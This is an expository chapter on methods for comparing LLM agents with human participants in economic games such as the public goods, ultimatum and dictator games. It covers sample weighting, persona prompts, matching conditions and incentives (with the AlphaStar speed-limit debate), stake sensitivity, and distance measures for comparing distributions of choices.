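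The agent gives 11 tokens. It looks too generous by 2 tokens compared with the plain average of 9.0, and too mean by 1.5 compared with the weighted average of 12.5. Both comparisons use the same behaviour from the agent and the people, so the difference comes only from the weighting.

The cost is precision, because the new average depends almost entirely on 20 people. Each of them counts 36 times as much as a student. If one of the 20 had given nothing instead of all 20 tokens, the weighted average would fall by 0.9 tokens, while the same change by a student would lower it by only 0.025. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares:

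100² ÷ (80 × 0.125² + 20 × 4.5²) = 10,000 ÷ 406.25 ≈ 25

The weighted average is therefore about as precise as one from 25 people chosen directly from the target population. If the standard deviation within each group is 7.75 tokens, weighting doubles the standard error from about 0.78 to 1.56. The agent gave 11 tokens, which is more than two and a half standard errors above the plain average but slightly less than one standard error below the weighted average. These data are fairly good evidence that the agent gives more than people in this student-heavy mix would, and weak evidence that it gives less than the target population. Recruiting 10 students and 90 others would have kept the standard error at 0.78.

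The choice of weights also determines which population the result describes. The European Social Survey supplies weights that make each country's sample resemble its population, and Wightman and colleagues used them where they could. They left out another set that gives large countries more weight, because they did not want those countries to drive the results. That is sensible for comparing countries, but the resulting average is not the average of all Europeans.

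### What weights cannot repair

Weighting assumes that the participants from each group resemble the members of that group who did not take part. In the example, the 20 non-students may all be people who live near the university and have free afternoons. Giving each of them a weight of 4.5 also gives more weight to people with free time. If people with less free time give less, the weighted average is too high, and researchers cannot detect this from the data.

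Recording more traits helps only if those traits explain the differences between groups. Wightman and colleagues found that countries differed in their agreement with the models, and reweighting respondents by education, income and other measured traits could not account for the gaps. In the games run by Henrich and colleagues, Los Angeles students offered 48% and the Machiguenga offered 26%. Matching the two groups by age and sex would probably have done little to close that gap.

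An empty group is a more obvious problem, because its share of the sample is zero and calculating its weight would mean dividing by that share. Suppose nobody over 65 took part, but people over 65 make up 20% of the target population and everyone else averages 12.5 tokens. They could average anything from 0 to 20, so the population's average could be anywhere from 10 to 14. The agent's 11 falls inside that range, so without further assumptions the researcher can't tell whether it gives too much or too little. Many researchers would merge the empty group with a neighbouring one, such as people aged 50 to 65, but this assumes that the two groups play alike.

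When researchers weight by several traits at once, some groups soon have no one in them. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, more than there are people in the sample. Researchers often match the total for each trait separately instead, so that the sample has the right share of women and the right share of graduates, but perhaps not the right share of women graduates.

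Weighting also can't correct for a task that means different things to different people. Wightman and colleagues cite a warning by Alemán and Woods that the value scales of the World Values Survey are not comparable outside rich democracies. Games have a similar problem. One researcher explained the ultimatum game to the Aché by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals, which made the game easier to understand but may also have reminded them of a sharing rule.

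### Giving the agent a persona

The researcher can instead keep the human sample as it is and assign demographic traits to the agent. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person with given traits, such as a 45-year-old farmer in Bolivia. The researcher can then build a panel of simulated people with the same mix of ages and countries as the human sample.

Giving the agent a persona that matches the human participants makes sense when the researcher wants a stand-in for people. It makes less sense when the agent will act under its own name. If a company plans to deploy an assistant without a persona, results from the assistant playing a Bolivian farmer describe a different agent from the one its customers will use.

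Persona prompts reproduce some real cultural differences. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT models closer to that country's people for 71% to 81% of countries, though the models still leaned Western. González Bonorino and colleagues used web searches to build cultural profiles of six small-scale societies, then had GPT-3.5 play games 100 times with each profile. The agents with Machiguenga and Tsimane profiles were more self-interested than the one with an Aché profile, which matches what anthropologists have observed.

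The simulated players behaved only partly like the real people. They rejected ultimatum offers more often, and the real Aché and Tsimane responders had rejected none. The profiles drew on sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, so they describe these societies mostly as WEIRD writers see them. Researchers had already published ultimatum results for five of the six societies, and those results may have been in the model's training text. González Bonorino and colleagues say the ideal test would be to run the simulation before anyone has played the game with the people being simulated.

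Changing the language of the prompt is not a reliable substitute for a persona. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two OpenAI models with people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing who had chosen between lotteries. The models' choices were further from the human ones when the prompts were in Chinese than in English, even for respondents whose daily language was closer to Chinese.

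More generally, persona prompts understate how much people within a group differ. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when prompts name a country or demographic traits, the answers are much more concentrated than those of real people. Suppose a researcher runs 10 student personas and 90 others in the public goods game. Every student persona gives 8 tokens and every other persona gives 13, which reproduces the difference between the human groups. The personas' average is 12.5, the same as the weighted human average. But their standard deviation is 1.5 tokens, compared with about 7.9 for the people, weighted in the same way, because the personas don't vary within each group, where most of the human variation lies.

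Prompts can also exaggerate what makes a group distinctive. If most of a model's training text about foragers describes their sharing customs, the model may portray every forager as sharing meat, when some real foragers would keep it.

Persona agents are also less consistent than people. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned eight groups of persona agents and 63 real people over 50 turns, with follow-up questions that built on earlier answers. They looked for contradictions, checked claims against the web and repeated the opening questions at the end. No group of agents matched the people's combined score. If an agent says it is 43 and later says it is 57, it is a doubtful match for a 43-year-old participant.

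### What else a persona prompt changes

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that changing one detail in a prompt also changes what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. They varied the price of a product and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in missing facts about the shopping trip. When the price was higher, the model also tended to give higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a rival product. In an experiment with people, the researcher sets the price at random, so it can't affect what participants paid last month. These side effects seem to have distorted the model's simulated demand, which first rose and then fell as the price increased. Among about 1,000 Americans, fewer said they would buy as the price rose.

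If a researcher changes a persona from "aged 25" to "aged 70", the model's responses may also reflect a different income, state of health and religion. Whether this is a fault depends on the claim being tested. Real 70-year-olds do differ from 25-year-olds in these ways, so testing a claim about how 70-year-olds play requires including the associated traits, provided the model represents them accurately, but testing whether age itself makes people more generous requires keeping everything else the same. The prompt is identical in both cases and doesn't specify which claim the researcher is testing.

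Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic traits to the prompt improved the simulated demand, but when they went from 14 traits to 30, the error first fell and then rose again. They suspect that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they specified the price of a rival drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers would be very unlikely to do this. Similarly, a persona prompt that mentions religion could lead the model to consider religion in a decision where most believers would not think of it.

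Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. For GPT-4o mini, this cut the average error in the predicted share of buyers from 53 percentage points to 40. Also training the model on human answers about other kinds of product reduced the error to 11, but that requires already having a lot of human data. The new prompt also has the model predict a customer's answer as an expert would, instead of answering as the customer. Its replies then measure how well it forecasts people's choices, which is useful for market research but doesn't show how the agent would choose for itself.

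## Matching the rules, the interface and the incentives

A person and an agent may choose differently only because they took different tests. Suppose the people in the invented study read a full page of rules and played two practice rounds, while the agent read a one-paragraph summary. The people give 10 tokens on average and the agent gives 11. The researcher can't tell whether the summary caused the whole gap or hid a larger one.

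| Condition | How it often differs | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People read the full text; the agent gets a summary | Use the same text and list every change |
| Practice rounds | Only the people practise | Give the agent the same rounds and keep them in its prompt |
| Memory of past moves | People forget; an agent may have a full transcript, or nothing if each round starts afresh | Show both the same written history |
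| Time | People tire or hurry | Record the time, and limit it only if the claim concerns speed |
| Tools | The agent can run code; people have no calculator | Give the tool to both or to neither |
| Reaction speed | Software acts within milliseconds | Delay or cap the agent's actions |
| Opponents | People play people; the agent plays copies of itself | Use the same opponents and describe them in the same words |
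| End of the game | Only one side knows the number of rounds | Tell both or neither |

It is easy to overlook whether the people and the agent both know when the game ends. Suppose people play the public goods game for ten rounds and know that there are ten. They give 10 tokens in each of the first nine rounds and 4 in the last, when nobody can punish them afterwards. The agent doesn't know when the game ends and gives 10 every time. The averages are 9.4 and 10, and the whole difference comes from the final round. The agent might also have given less in that round if it had known it was the last.

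Opponents are harder to match. The rock-paper-scissors study described earlier matched them by having people and LLMs play against the same 15 computer programs. If the original game was between people, a researcher can replay recorded human moves to the agent, but those moves won't change in response to what the agent does.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, advise researchers to ask an LLM one question at a time, keep the earlier dialogue, and let it answer freely. When they offered multiple-choice answers instead, all four models they tested changed their choices in about half of the games. They also recommend worked examples and comprehension questions for complex tasks, as in experiments with people. Nearly all of the 12 published LLM studies they reviewed left these out.

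### When equal conditions are unfair

Identical conditions can put one side at a disadvantage unrelated to what the study is testing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology to this problem. Competence is what a person or system knows, and performance is what it does in a particular test. For example, babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them objects that seem to float.

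Firestone describes three ways to allow for such limits, using examples from image recognition. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing, but the network also receives finer detail than people can see on a screen. When researchers first passed the pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool the networks also made the cat look more like a dog to people.

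Researchers can also impose a machine's limitation on people. Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, because they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

A fair comparison sometimes requires giving people and AI systems different tasks. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Neural networks showed a similar sharp drop when researchers tested them on patches selected for networks. Earlier researchers had found only a gradual decline in networks, which seemed to show a deep difference from people, but they had used patches selected for people.

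In an economic game, a prompt that permits only a number as the answer may handicap a model that doesn't reason before it replies, whereas a person given the same instruction can still think first. Whether to remove this restriction depends on the claim. Removing it gives a better measure of what the model can work out, but keeping it shows how the agent will behave if a company deploys it with the same restriction. The researcher should decide on such adjustments in advance, because otherwise it is tempting to keep adjusting until the agent looks human.

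The same settings can also be harder for people than for a machine, or the reverse. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used existing data on people naming objects in distorted pictures. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing, so their errors there were a poor standard for judging a machine's errors. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the conditions by how much they lowered people's accuracy rather than by the amount of blur or noise. By the same reasoning, a 30-second limit that rushes most people may not constrain an LLM at all.

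A fair comparison allows for the limits of people as well as those of machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". Recording what people do under the chosen conditions is the best protection against this.

### AlphaStar and the speed limit

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. It won all five games against each player. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and people soon argued about whether the matches had been fair.

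Measured in actions per minute, the usual measure of a player's speed, AlphaStar looked slow. DeepMind had capped it at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) compares it with MaNa, one of the professionals it played, in their second game. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 and MaNa reached 615.

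But MaNa peaked early on, while switching between groups of units without giving them orders, whereas AlphaStar peaked in battle, while giving precise commands. Korzekwa examined bursts of activity in these five games and in 15 games between professionals. In combat, the professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he couldn't say with confidence that any of them exceeded 400 to 450. In 14 cases, AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat. He concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thinks this is harder to establish than many critics assumed.

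AlphaStar could also see every part of the map that wasn't hidden at once, while people have to move a camera around it. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind said in an online discussion that the team had allowed this wider view mostly for computational reasons. A version with a camera lost to MaNa in January 2019, but it had trained for only half as long, so its defeat doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

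DeepMind imposed stricter limits on a later version of AlphaStar, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. It could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, or 264 per minute. It viewed the map through the game's camera and took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed. It still had some advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

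DeepMind had agreed these conditions with professional players and with Blizzard, the game's publisher, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in such matches. They also tried other speed limits in a simplified version of the training. Both tighter and looser limits lowered performance, the looser ones possibly because the agent put more effort into fine control of its units and less into varied strategies. A speed limit can therefore change what an agent learns as well as how fast it plays, so researchers cannot correct for a mismatch afterwards by subtracting a fixed advantage.

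### What payment changes in people

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, so someone who gives away 5 of 20 tokens ends up with less money. Researchers can give an LLM agent the same payment instructions, but they can't actually pay it.

How much incentives matter depends on the task. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments and found that payment most often had no effect on average performance, though higher pay usually reduced the variation in results. Pay tended to help where more effort produces better answers. It also tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks.

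Bonus pay had a small effect on performance in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which had people answer test questions alone and with a chatbot's help. In one pilot, 100 people received only a fixed $5 fee, while in another, 60 people received the same fee plus a bonus of $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30. For the mathematics questions, the two pilots shared 27 combinations of difficulty, chatbot and way of answering. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of them, and by about 3 percentage points overall.

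If the bonus made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least 19 of them would favour the bonus by chance about 2.6% of the time. But the same people contributed to several comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. The two pilots were also separate studies, so their participants may have differed in other ways.

A bonus for correct answers also gives people a reason to cheat by looking them up. Chang and colleagues made participants promise repeatedly not to use outside tools, warned them that using them could affect their pay, and disabled copying of the question text. They then looked at 66 cases in which someone changed a wrong answer to a right one after talking to the chatbot, and in 63 the new answer matched the chatbot's. This is weak evidence against cheating, because a correct answer from an outside tool would also have matched a correct answer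 from the chatbot. People with the weaker chatbot still did worse, which is stronger evidence because outside tools should have narrowed that gap.

Payment matters even in a dictator game, which has no correct answer, because it changes what generosity costs the player. Forsythe and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, found that dictators gave away more when the money was imaginary. Suppose the same happens in the invented public goods game, where paid people give 10 tokens on average and unpaid people give 12. The agent, which gives 11, is then more generous than the paid people and less generous than the unpaid ones.

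### Very high stakes

Even people who know the money is real may treat a small sum differently from a large one. Andersen and co-authors (2011) tested this in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made very high stakes affordable. They had 458 pairs play the ultimatum game for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, equivalent to between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) summarise the study and repeat it with LLMs in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*.

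The average offer fell from 24.2% of the sum at the lowest stake to 12.1% at the highest, but the amount offered rose from about 5 rupees to about 2,400. A responder who refused the average offer would have lost less than half an hour's wages at the lowest stake and nearly 200 hours' wages at the highest. Responders became less likely to reject low offers as the stakes rose, so proposers may have offered a smaller share both because they felt safer and because generosity cost more.

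Only 24 proposers played for 20,000 rupees, and the fall between the two highest stakes could easily be due to chance. Polachek and colleagues cite Larney and co-authors' warning that the sample was too small to show whether the pattern is general.

The instructions also matter. Andersen and co-authors wanted low offers at every stake, so they told proposers that a responder who cared only about money should accept any positive amount. Proposers offered 19% of the stake on average, compared with about 40% in ultimatum games generally. If a researcher gave an agent neutral instructions and compared its offers with these, they could mistake an effect of the wording for generosity in the agent.

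### What stated stakes change in models

Polachek and colleagues kept the original wording, with short additions at the beginning and end, and tested ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. They added a stake of 200,000 rupees, which cost nothing because nobody received the money. Each model made 150 offers at each stake for each of two stated wealth levels. The table gives the average share offered by people and by six of the models.

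| Stake in rupees | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2% | 17.4% | 14.4% | 12.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 44.3% | 42.6% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 18.2% | 32.1% | 25.3% | 20.1% |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8% | 37.0% | 7.8% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
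| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

(The appendix gives an identifier for Opus 4.5 beside the name Opus 4.1 and one for GPT-5 beside GPT-5.1, so the exact versions are uncertain.)

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share every time the stakes rose, but it offered far less than people throughout. GPT-5.1's share also fell with each increase across the four stakes that people faced, although it offered far more than they did. GPT-4's average offer was close to the human average, but it offered a larger share of 20,000 rupees than of 20.

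Polachek and colleagues also estimated how each model's offers changed with the stake, using a regression on the logarithm of the stake. The coefficient for people was −0.020. A tenfold increase adds ln(10) ≈ 2.3 to the logarithm, so the predicted change in the share offered is

−0.020 × 2.3 ≈ −0.046

or a fall of 4.6 percentage points. The coefficients for the ten models ranged from −0.010 to +0.003, which means anything from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.7.

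Those estimates combine two versions of the prompt. Both opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and one repeated the instruction near the end. The repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by about 21. By comparison, raising the stake a thousandfold changed people's average offer by only 12 points. The repetition also nearly removed Opus 4.1's response to stakes, changing its coefficient from −0.019, almost the same as people's, to −0.002.

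Wealth stated in the prompt also had a large effect on some models. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offered about 15 points less when given 493 rupees to start with. Prior wealth had no clear effect on people, who had earned it in an earlier task instead of reading about it.

Five of the ten models offered more as ultimatum proposers than as dictators, which is sensible because only the ultimatum game lets the recipient reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the other five failed to understand this difference. But the ultimatum prompt also contained a longer argument for low offers than the dictator prompt did, which may have lowered the models' ultimatum offers. Andersen and co-authors did not run a dictator game, so this contrast has no human baseline with the same stakes and wording.

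It's unclear whether the models' offers were attempts to earn rupees or predictions about people, because every prompt asked for a human-like response. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 settled on 5 rupees out of 20 after considering the minimum offer that the instructions favoured, the shares people had offered in earlier experiments and the answer the user might want. Such written reasoning may not fully explain a model's choice, but here it includes several goals besides money.

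Wang, Yao and colleagues suspect that removing the promise of payment from a prompt would change an LLM's behaviour little, since an LLM has no built-in desire for money. The stakes experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the promised payment but never removed it. A researcher can easily test it by running the agent with and without the payment sentence.

### Comparing paid people with unpaid models

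One remedy is to leave the human participants unpaid, like the model. Neither then earns money from its choices, and both can read the same hypothetical instructions. The comparison still assumes that a model responds to imaginary money much as people do. Someone who imagines winning $100 knows what money is for, and may enjoy looking generous at no cost. A model may be following the prompt or giving the kind of answer its training rewarded.

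Unpaid people are also the wrong comparison group for a claim about how people behave with their own money. A researcher who can afford it should test both paid and unpaid people. In the invented example, the agent gave 11 tokens, paid people gave 10 and unpaid people gave 12. If the researcher allows a gap of two tokens, the agent passes against both groups. An agent that gave 13 would pass only against the unpaid people.

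Testing both people and the agent at several stake levels can reveal a difference that testing at one level would miss. Suppose people in the public goods game give 10 tokens when each token is worth little and 8 when each is worth ten times as much, while the agent gives 11 both times. The gap grows from one token to three. But high stakes are expensive. In the Indian study, the 24 games for 20,000 rupees would have cost almost $10,000 if every responder had accepted, compared with about $80 for the 201 games at the lowest stake.

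This design also assumes that a model interprets a larger number as a larger gain. A researcher could check by giving it 20 rupees to divide in some runs and 2,000 paise, the same amount, in others. If the share it offers changes, the model is responding at least partly to the number or the wording.

Testing several stakes lets the researcher compare how much people and the agent change their behaviour as the stake rises, which removes the effect of any constant tendency to be generous. In the invented example, people give two tokens fewer at the higher stake and the agent's gift doesn't change, so their responses to the stake differ by two tokens. The method assumes that if the model and people weighed money against other goals in the same way, larger stakes would affect their choices in the same way. A model that only gives whatever answer seems acceptable could fail this test, or pass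 it by reproducing what people have written about stakes.

A match in the average response can also be misleading. With the basic prompt, Opus 4.1's coefficient was almost the same as people's, but its offers rose from 22.8% to 37.0% and then fell to 7.8% as the stake increased. The comparison also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original offer. Between stakes of 20 and 20,000 rupees, Gemini 1.5 Pro's offer fell by 5.8 percentage points, about half as much as people's. But that drop was nearly all of Gemini's original offer, while people's offers fell by half.

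Measuring a response also takes more people. If 24 people play at each stake and their choices vary as much as in the invented study, the standard error of each average is again 1.58 tokens, and that of the difference between them is

√(1.58² + 1.58²) ≈ 2.2 tokens

The two-token fall in the example is smaller than this. Testing the same people at both stakes would often give a more precise estimate, but people who see both stakes may guess what the researcher is looking for.

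A more ambitious remedy is to give each side a reward that suits it. Firestone points out that psychologists reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because giving dollars to rats would test something else. A suitable reward for AlphaStar is fairly clear, since its training rewarded winning games. An LLM agent could play for extra computing time that it can use later in its task. But this assumes that more computing time helps it do something its training rewarded, which outsiders usually can't verify for a commercial model. There is also no standard way to compare the value of an hour of computing to an agent with the value of a day's wages to a person, so even this design can't show that the two sides are playing for equal stakes.

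## Measuring the distance between two sets of choices

A researcher comparing an agent with people needs to measure how far apart their choices are, but published studies often establish only the direction of the difference. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* lists fifteen studies that compare LLMs with people in strategic games, and most found the LLMs fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution. The size of the difference could rarely be extracted from the abstracts, and the studies measured outcomes that were too different to pool.

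The size of the distance also depends on the measure. In the invented study, 30% of the people give nothing, 40% give 10 tokens and 30% give 20, while the agent gives 10 tokens in 90% of its runs and 20 in the other 10%. The distance between these two distributions is one token by one measure, five tokens by another and infinite by a third.

### Means and shares

The difference in means is 11 − 10 = 1 token. This is the right measure for a claim about totals, such as how much would be in the pot if agents replaced people. To compare games with different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the human standard deviation, which gives 1/7.75 ≈ 0.13 here. Neither figure reflects how the choices are spread.

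Total variation distance compares the share of each possible choice. Add up the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs, and halve the sum:

½ × (|0.3 − 0| + |0.4 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1|) = ½ × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.5

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no choice in common. At 0.5, half of the agent's choices would have to change to match the people's. The distance also limits how well anyone could tell the two apart. Suppose a judge knows both distributions and sees one choice, which is equally likely to come from a person or the agent. The judge's best strategy is to guess whichever of the two makes that choice more often. This is right (1 + distance)/2 of the time, or 75% at a distance of 0.5.

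Total variation doesn't depend on how far apart the choices are. If everyone gave 10 tokens and an agent always gave 11, the distance would be 1, the same as for an agent that always gave 20. Grouping nearby amounts into bins helps, but two amounts on either side of a boundary still count as completely different.

### How far the choices would have to move

The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth along the scale from 0 to 20. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share moved times how far it moves. To turn the people's choices into the agent's, move the 30% at 0 up to 10, and move 20% from 20 down to 10:

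0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 tokens

The difference in means is only 1 because it subtracts the downward moves from the upward ones, 3 − 2. Researchers often divide the Wasserstein distance by the width of the scale, which gives 5/20 = 25%.

Moving a choice from 0 to 1 token adds as much to this distance as moving it from 10 to 11, even though only the first move turns a free-rider into a contributor. The measure also requires options with a meaningful order. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used it for economic games but not for a survey about what households would do with extra income. The answers included saving all of it, paying down debts, and spending some while saving some, which have no natural distance between them.

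### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the choice nobody made

For unordered options, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how badly one distribution predicts choices drawn from another. For each option, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares, weight it by the option's share in the distribution that supplied the choices, and add up the results. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the people's shares are used to predict the agent's choices, the divergence is

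0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.89 bits

The agent never gives 0, so that option adds nothing. In the other direction, the agent's shares are used to predict the people's choices, and the first term is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0). This is infinite because three in ten people give 0 and the agent never does.

An infinite result is hard to use and may be wrong. The agent played only 500 times, so a choice it makes once in 5,000 runs would probably not have come up. Saxena and colleagues avoid the problem by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely, into each distribution. In the running example, this reduces the divergence to 1.95 bits. Mixing in 0.1% would give 2.95 bits, so the result depends heavily on a number the researcher picked for convenience. Saxena and colleagues also warn that KL divergence strongly penalises models that leave some bins empty.

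The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves this differently, by comparing each distribution with the average of the two and then averaging the results. The average has a zero only where both distributions do, so the divergence is always finite. Measured in bits, it never exceeds 1, and here it is about 0.26.

### A behavioural Turing test

Mei and colleagues instead based their test, described earlier, on Alan Turing's proposal that a judge should try to tell a machine from a person. They draw one choice at random from the chatbot's record and compare it with the choice of a randomly drawn person. The chatbot wins if its choice is more common among people, and the two tie if the choices are equally common.

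The human data came from MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments, where the 88,595 people played between 2015 and 2023. The chatbots were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023. Each played most roles 30 times in separate sessions, with no real payment. Mei and colleagues made 10,000 draws for each comparison and compared people with other people as a benchmark. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

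| Game and role | GPT-4 wins / ties / loses | Random person wins / ties / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all games | 45.2% / 23.5% / 31.3% | 39.5% / 21.1% / 39.5% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 66.1% / 33.9% / 0% | 39.6% / 20.6% / 39.8% |
| Public goods | 63.4% / 20.6% / 15.9% | 42.9% / 14.1% / 43.1% |
| Trust, investor | 24.8% / 10.0% / 65.2% | 42.4% / 15.0% / 42.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% / 45.9% / 50.3% | 24.8% / 50.5% / 24.8% |

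GPT-4 passed on average, while GPT-3.5 failed, winning 30.0% of the time and losing 45.3%. When proposing a split in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 always offered half, the most common human offer, and so never lost. As an investor, it generally invested half, whereas people tended towards the extremes. It usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while a narrow majority of people defected.

Both chatbots are now obsolete, but later models have produced similar results. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, ran the same test on models from five developers, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate, at 46.4%. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues reported results for eight LLMs, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, in five of the games. Several won more often than people do against other people.

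### Typical choices and whole distributions

The invented agent would also pass. It wins when it gives 10 and the person gives something else, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of pairs. It loses only when it gives 20 and the person gives 10, which happens in 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of pairs. The other 42% are ties. A person compared with another person wins 24% of pairs, ties 52% and loses 24%.

The next table compares this agent with three others: one that copies the people's distribution exactly, one that gives 10 every time, and one that picks 0, 10 or 20 with equal probability.

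| Agent | Difference in means | Total variation | Wasserstein | Turing test: wins / ties / loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the people | 0 | 0 | 0 tokens | 24% / 52% / 24% |
| The invented agent | 1 token | 0.5 | 5 tokens | 54% / 42% / 4% |
| Always gives 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 tokens | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0.07 | 0.67 tokens | 20% / 53% / 27% |

Of the four agents, the one that always gives 10 has the best Turing test result and the worst Wasserstein distance. The exact copy does much worse on the Turing test because it also reproduces the people's less common choices. An agent can therefore pass a test of typical choices while failing tests that compare whole distributions.

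The Turing test is also sensitive to small changes in the human data. Suppose the people's shares were 35%, 30% and 35% instead of 30%, 40% and 30%. Giving 10 would then be the least common choice, and the agent's win rate would fall from 54% to 3% without any change in its behaviour. The Wasserstein distance would rise only from 5 tokens to 6. Saxena and colleagues saw the same problem in their household survey, where the Turing test results varied much more than KL divergence when they resampled the data.

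Their results for the economic games show how far typicality and distribution can diverge in real models. They compared the LLMs with decision models, a new kind of model that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing an answer. The four leading decision models won less often than every LLM, but they were closer to the human distribution by Wasserstein distance in 79 of 80 comparisons. The other comparison showed no significant difference.

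Saxena and colleagues also compared the decision models with a player who picks at random from ten equal bins. Combining the two sets of published differences shows that every LLM was further from the human distribution than this random player was. GPT-6 Sol was further away by about 16% of the scale, Gemini 4 Argon by 15% and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 10%. The win rates of these three models were 23 to 27 percentage points higher than the random player's.

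It is hard for an agent to match people more closely than a random player does here, because people's choices in some of these games are close to evenly spread. A small distance in one game is also poor evidence that an agent would respond to a change as people do. The random agent in the table above is only 0.67 tokens from the people, yet it would still pick at random if the researcher doubled the return on contributions.

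### Predicting one person or a population

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the MobLab records to test 20 models. In one task, each model read the rules of a game and gave its opening move, and the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between its moves and people's on a scale of 0 to 100. They also resampled the human data to estimate the distance that sampling noise alone would produce, which was 2.0. The distance was 26.7 for Claude Opus 5, 24.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the closest model, a small one trained on social science data, had a distance of 16.3.

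Across nine tasks, including personality surveys, the standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models was 53% to 70% of the human one. Claude Opus 5 had the narrowest spread of the models for which Huang and colleagues give this figure, and also the most accurate mean. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93%. Two sets of choices can have the same standard deviation but different shapes. An agent that gave 2 tokens half the time and 18 the other half would have a standard deviation of 8, close to the people's 7.75 in the invented study, but it would never make any of the three choices they made.

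Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at reproducing distributions and eighteenth at predicting individuals. A model that matches the population's distribution exactly can predict individuals worse than one that makes the same guess for everyone. Suppose a model has to guess each person's contribution in the invented study and has no information about any individual. If it guesses 10 tokens every time, it is wrong by 10 tokens for 60% of the people, so its average error is 6 tokens. If it draws its guesses from the people's own distribution, its average error is 8.4 tokens.

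Better information about each person would reduce this conflict, and training can improve predictions of both distributions and individuals. Huang and colleagues trained two open models on a broad set of behavioural data. The models' performance improved by 46% to 63% on distributions but by only 4% to 12% on individuals.

### One model against many people

Mei and colleagues respond to the objection that their chatbots' choices were too narrow. They suggest that a chatbot's choices may vary about as much as one person's would if that person were asked repeatedly, since all the choices come from one system. A narrow range of choices can still be human, as when one person gives 10 tokens every time.

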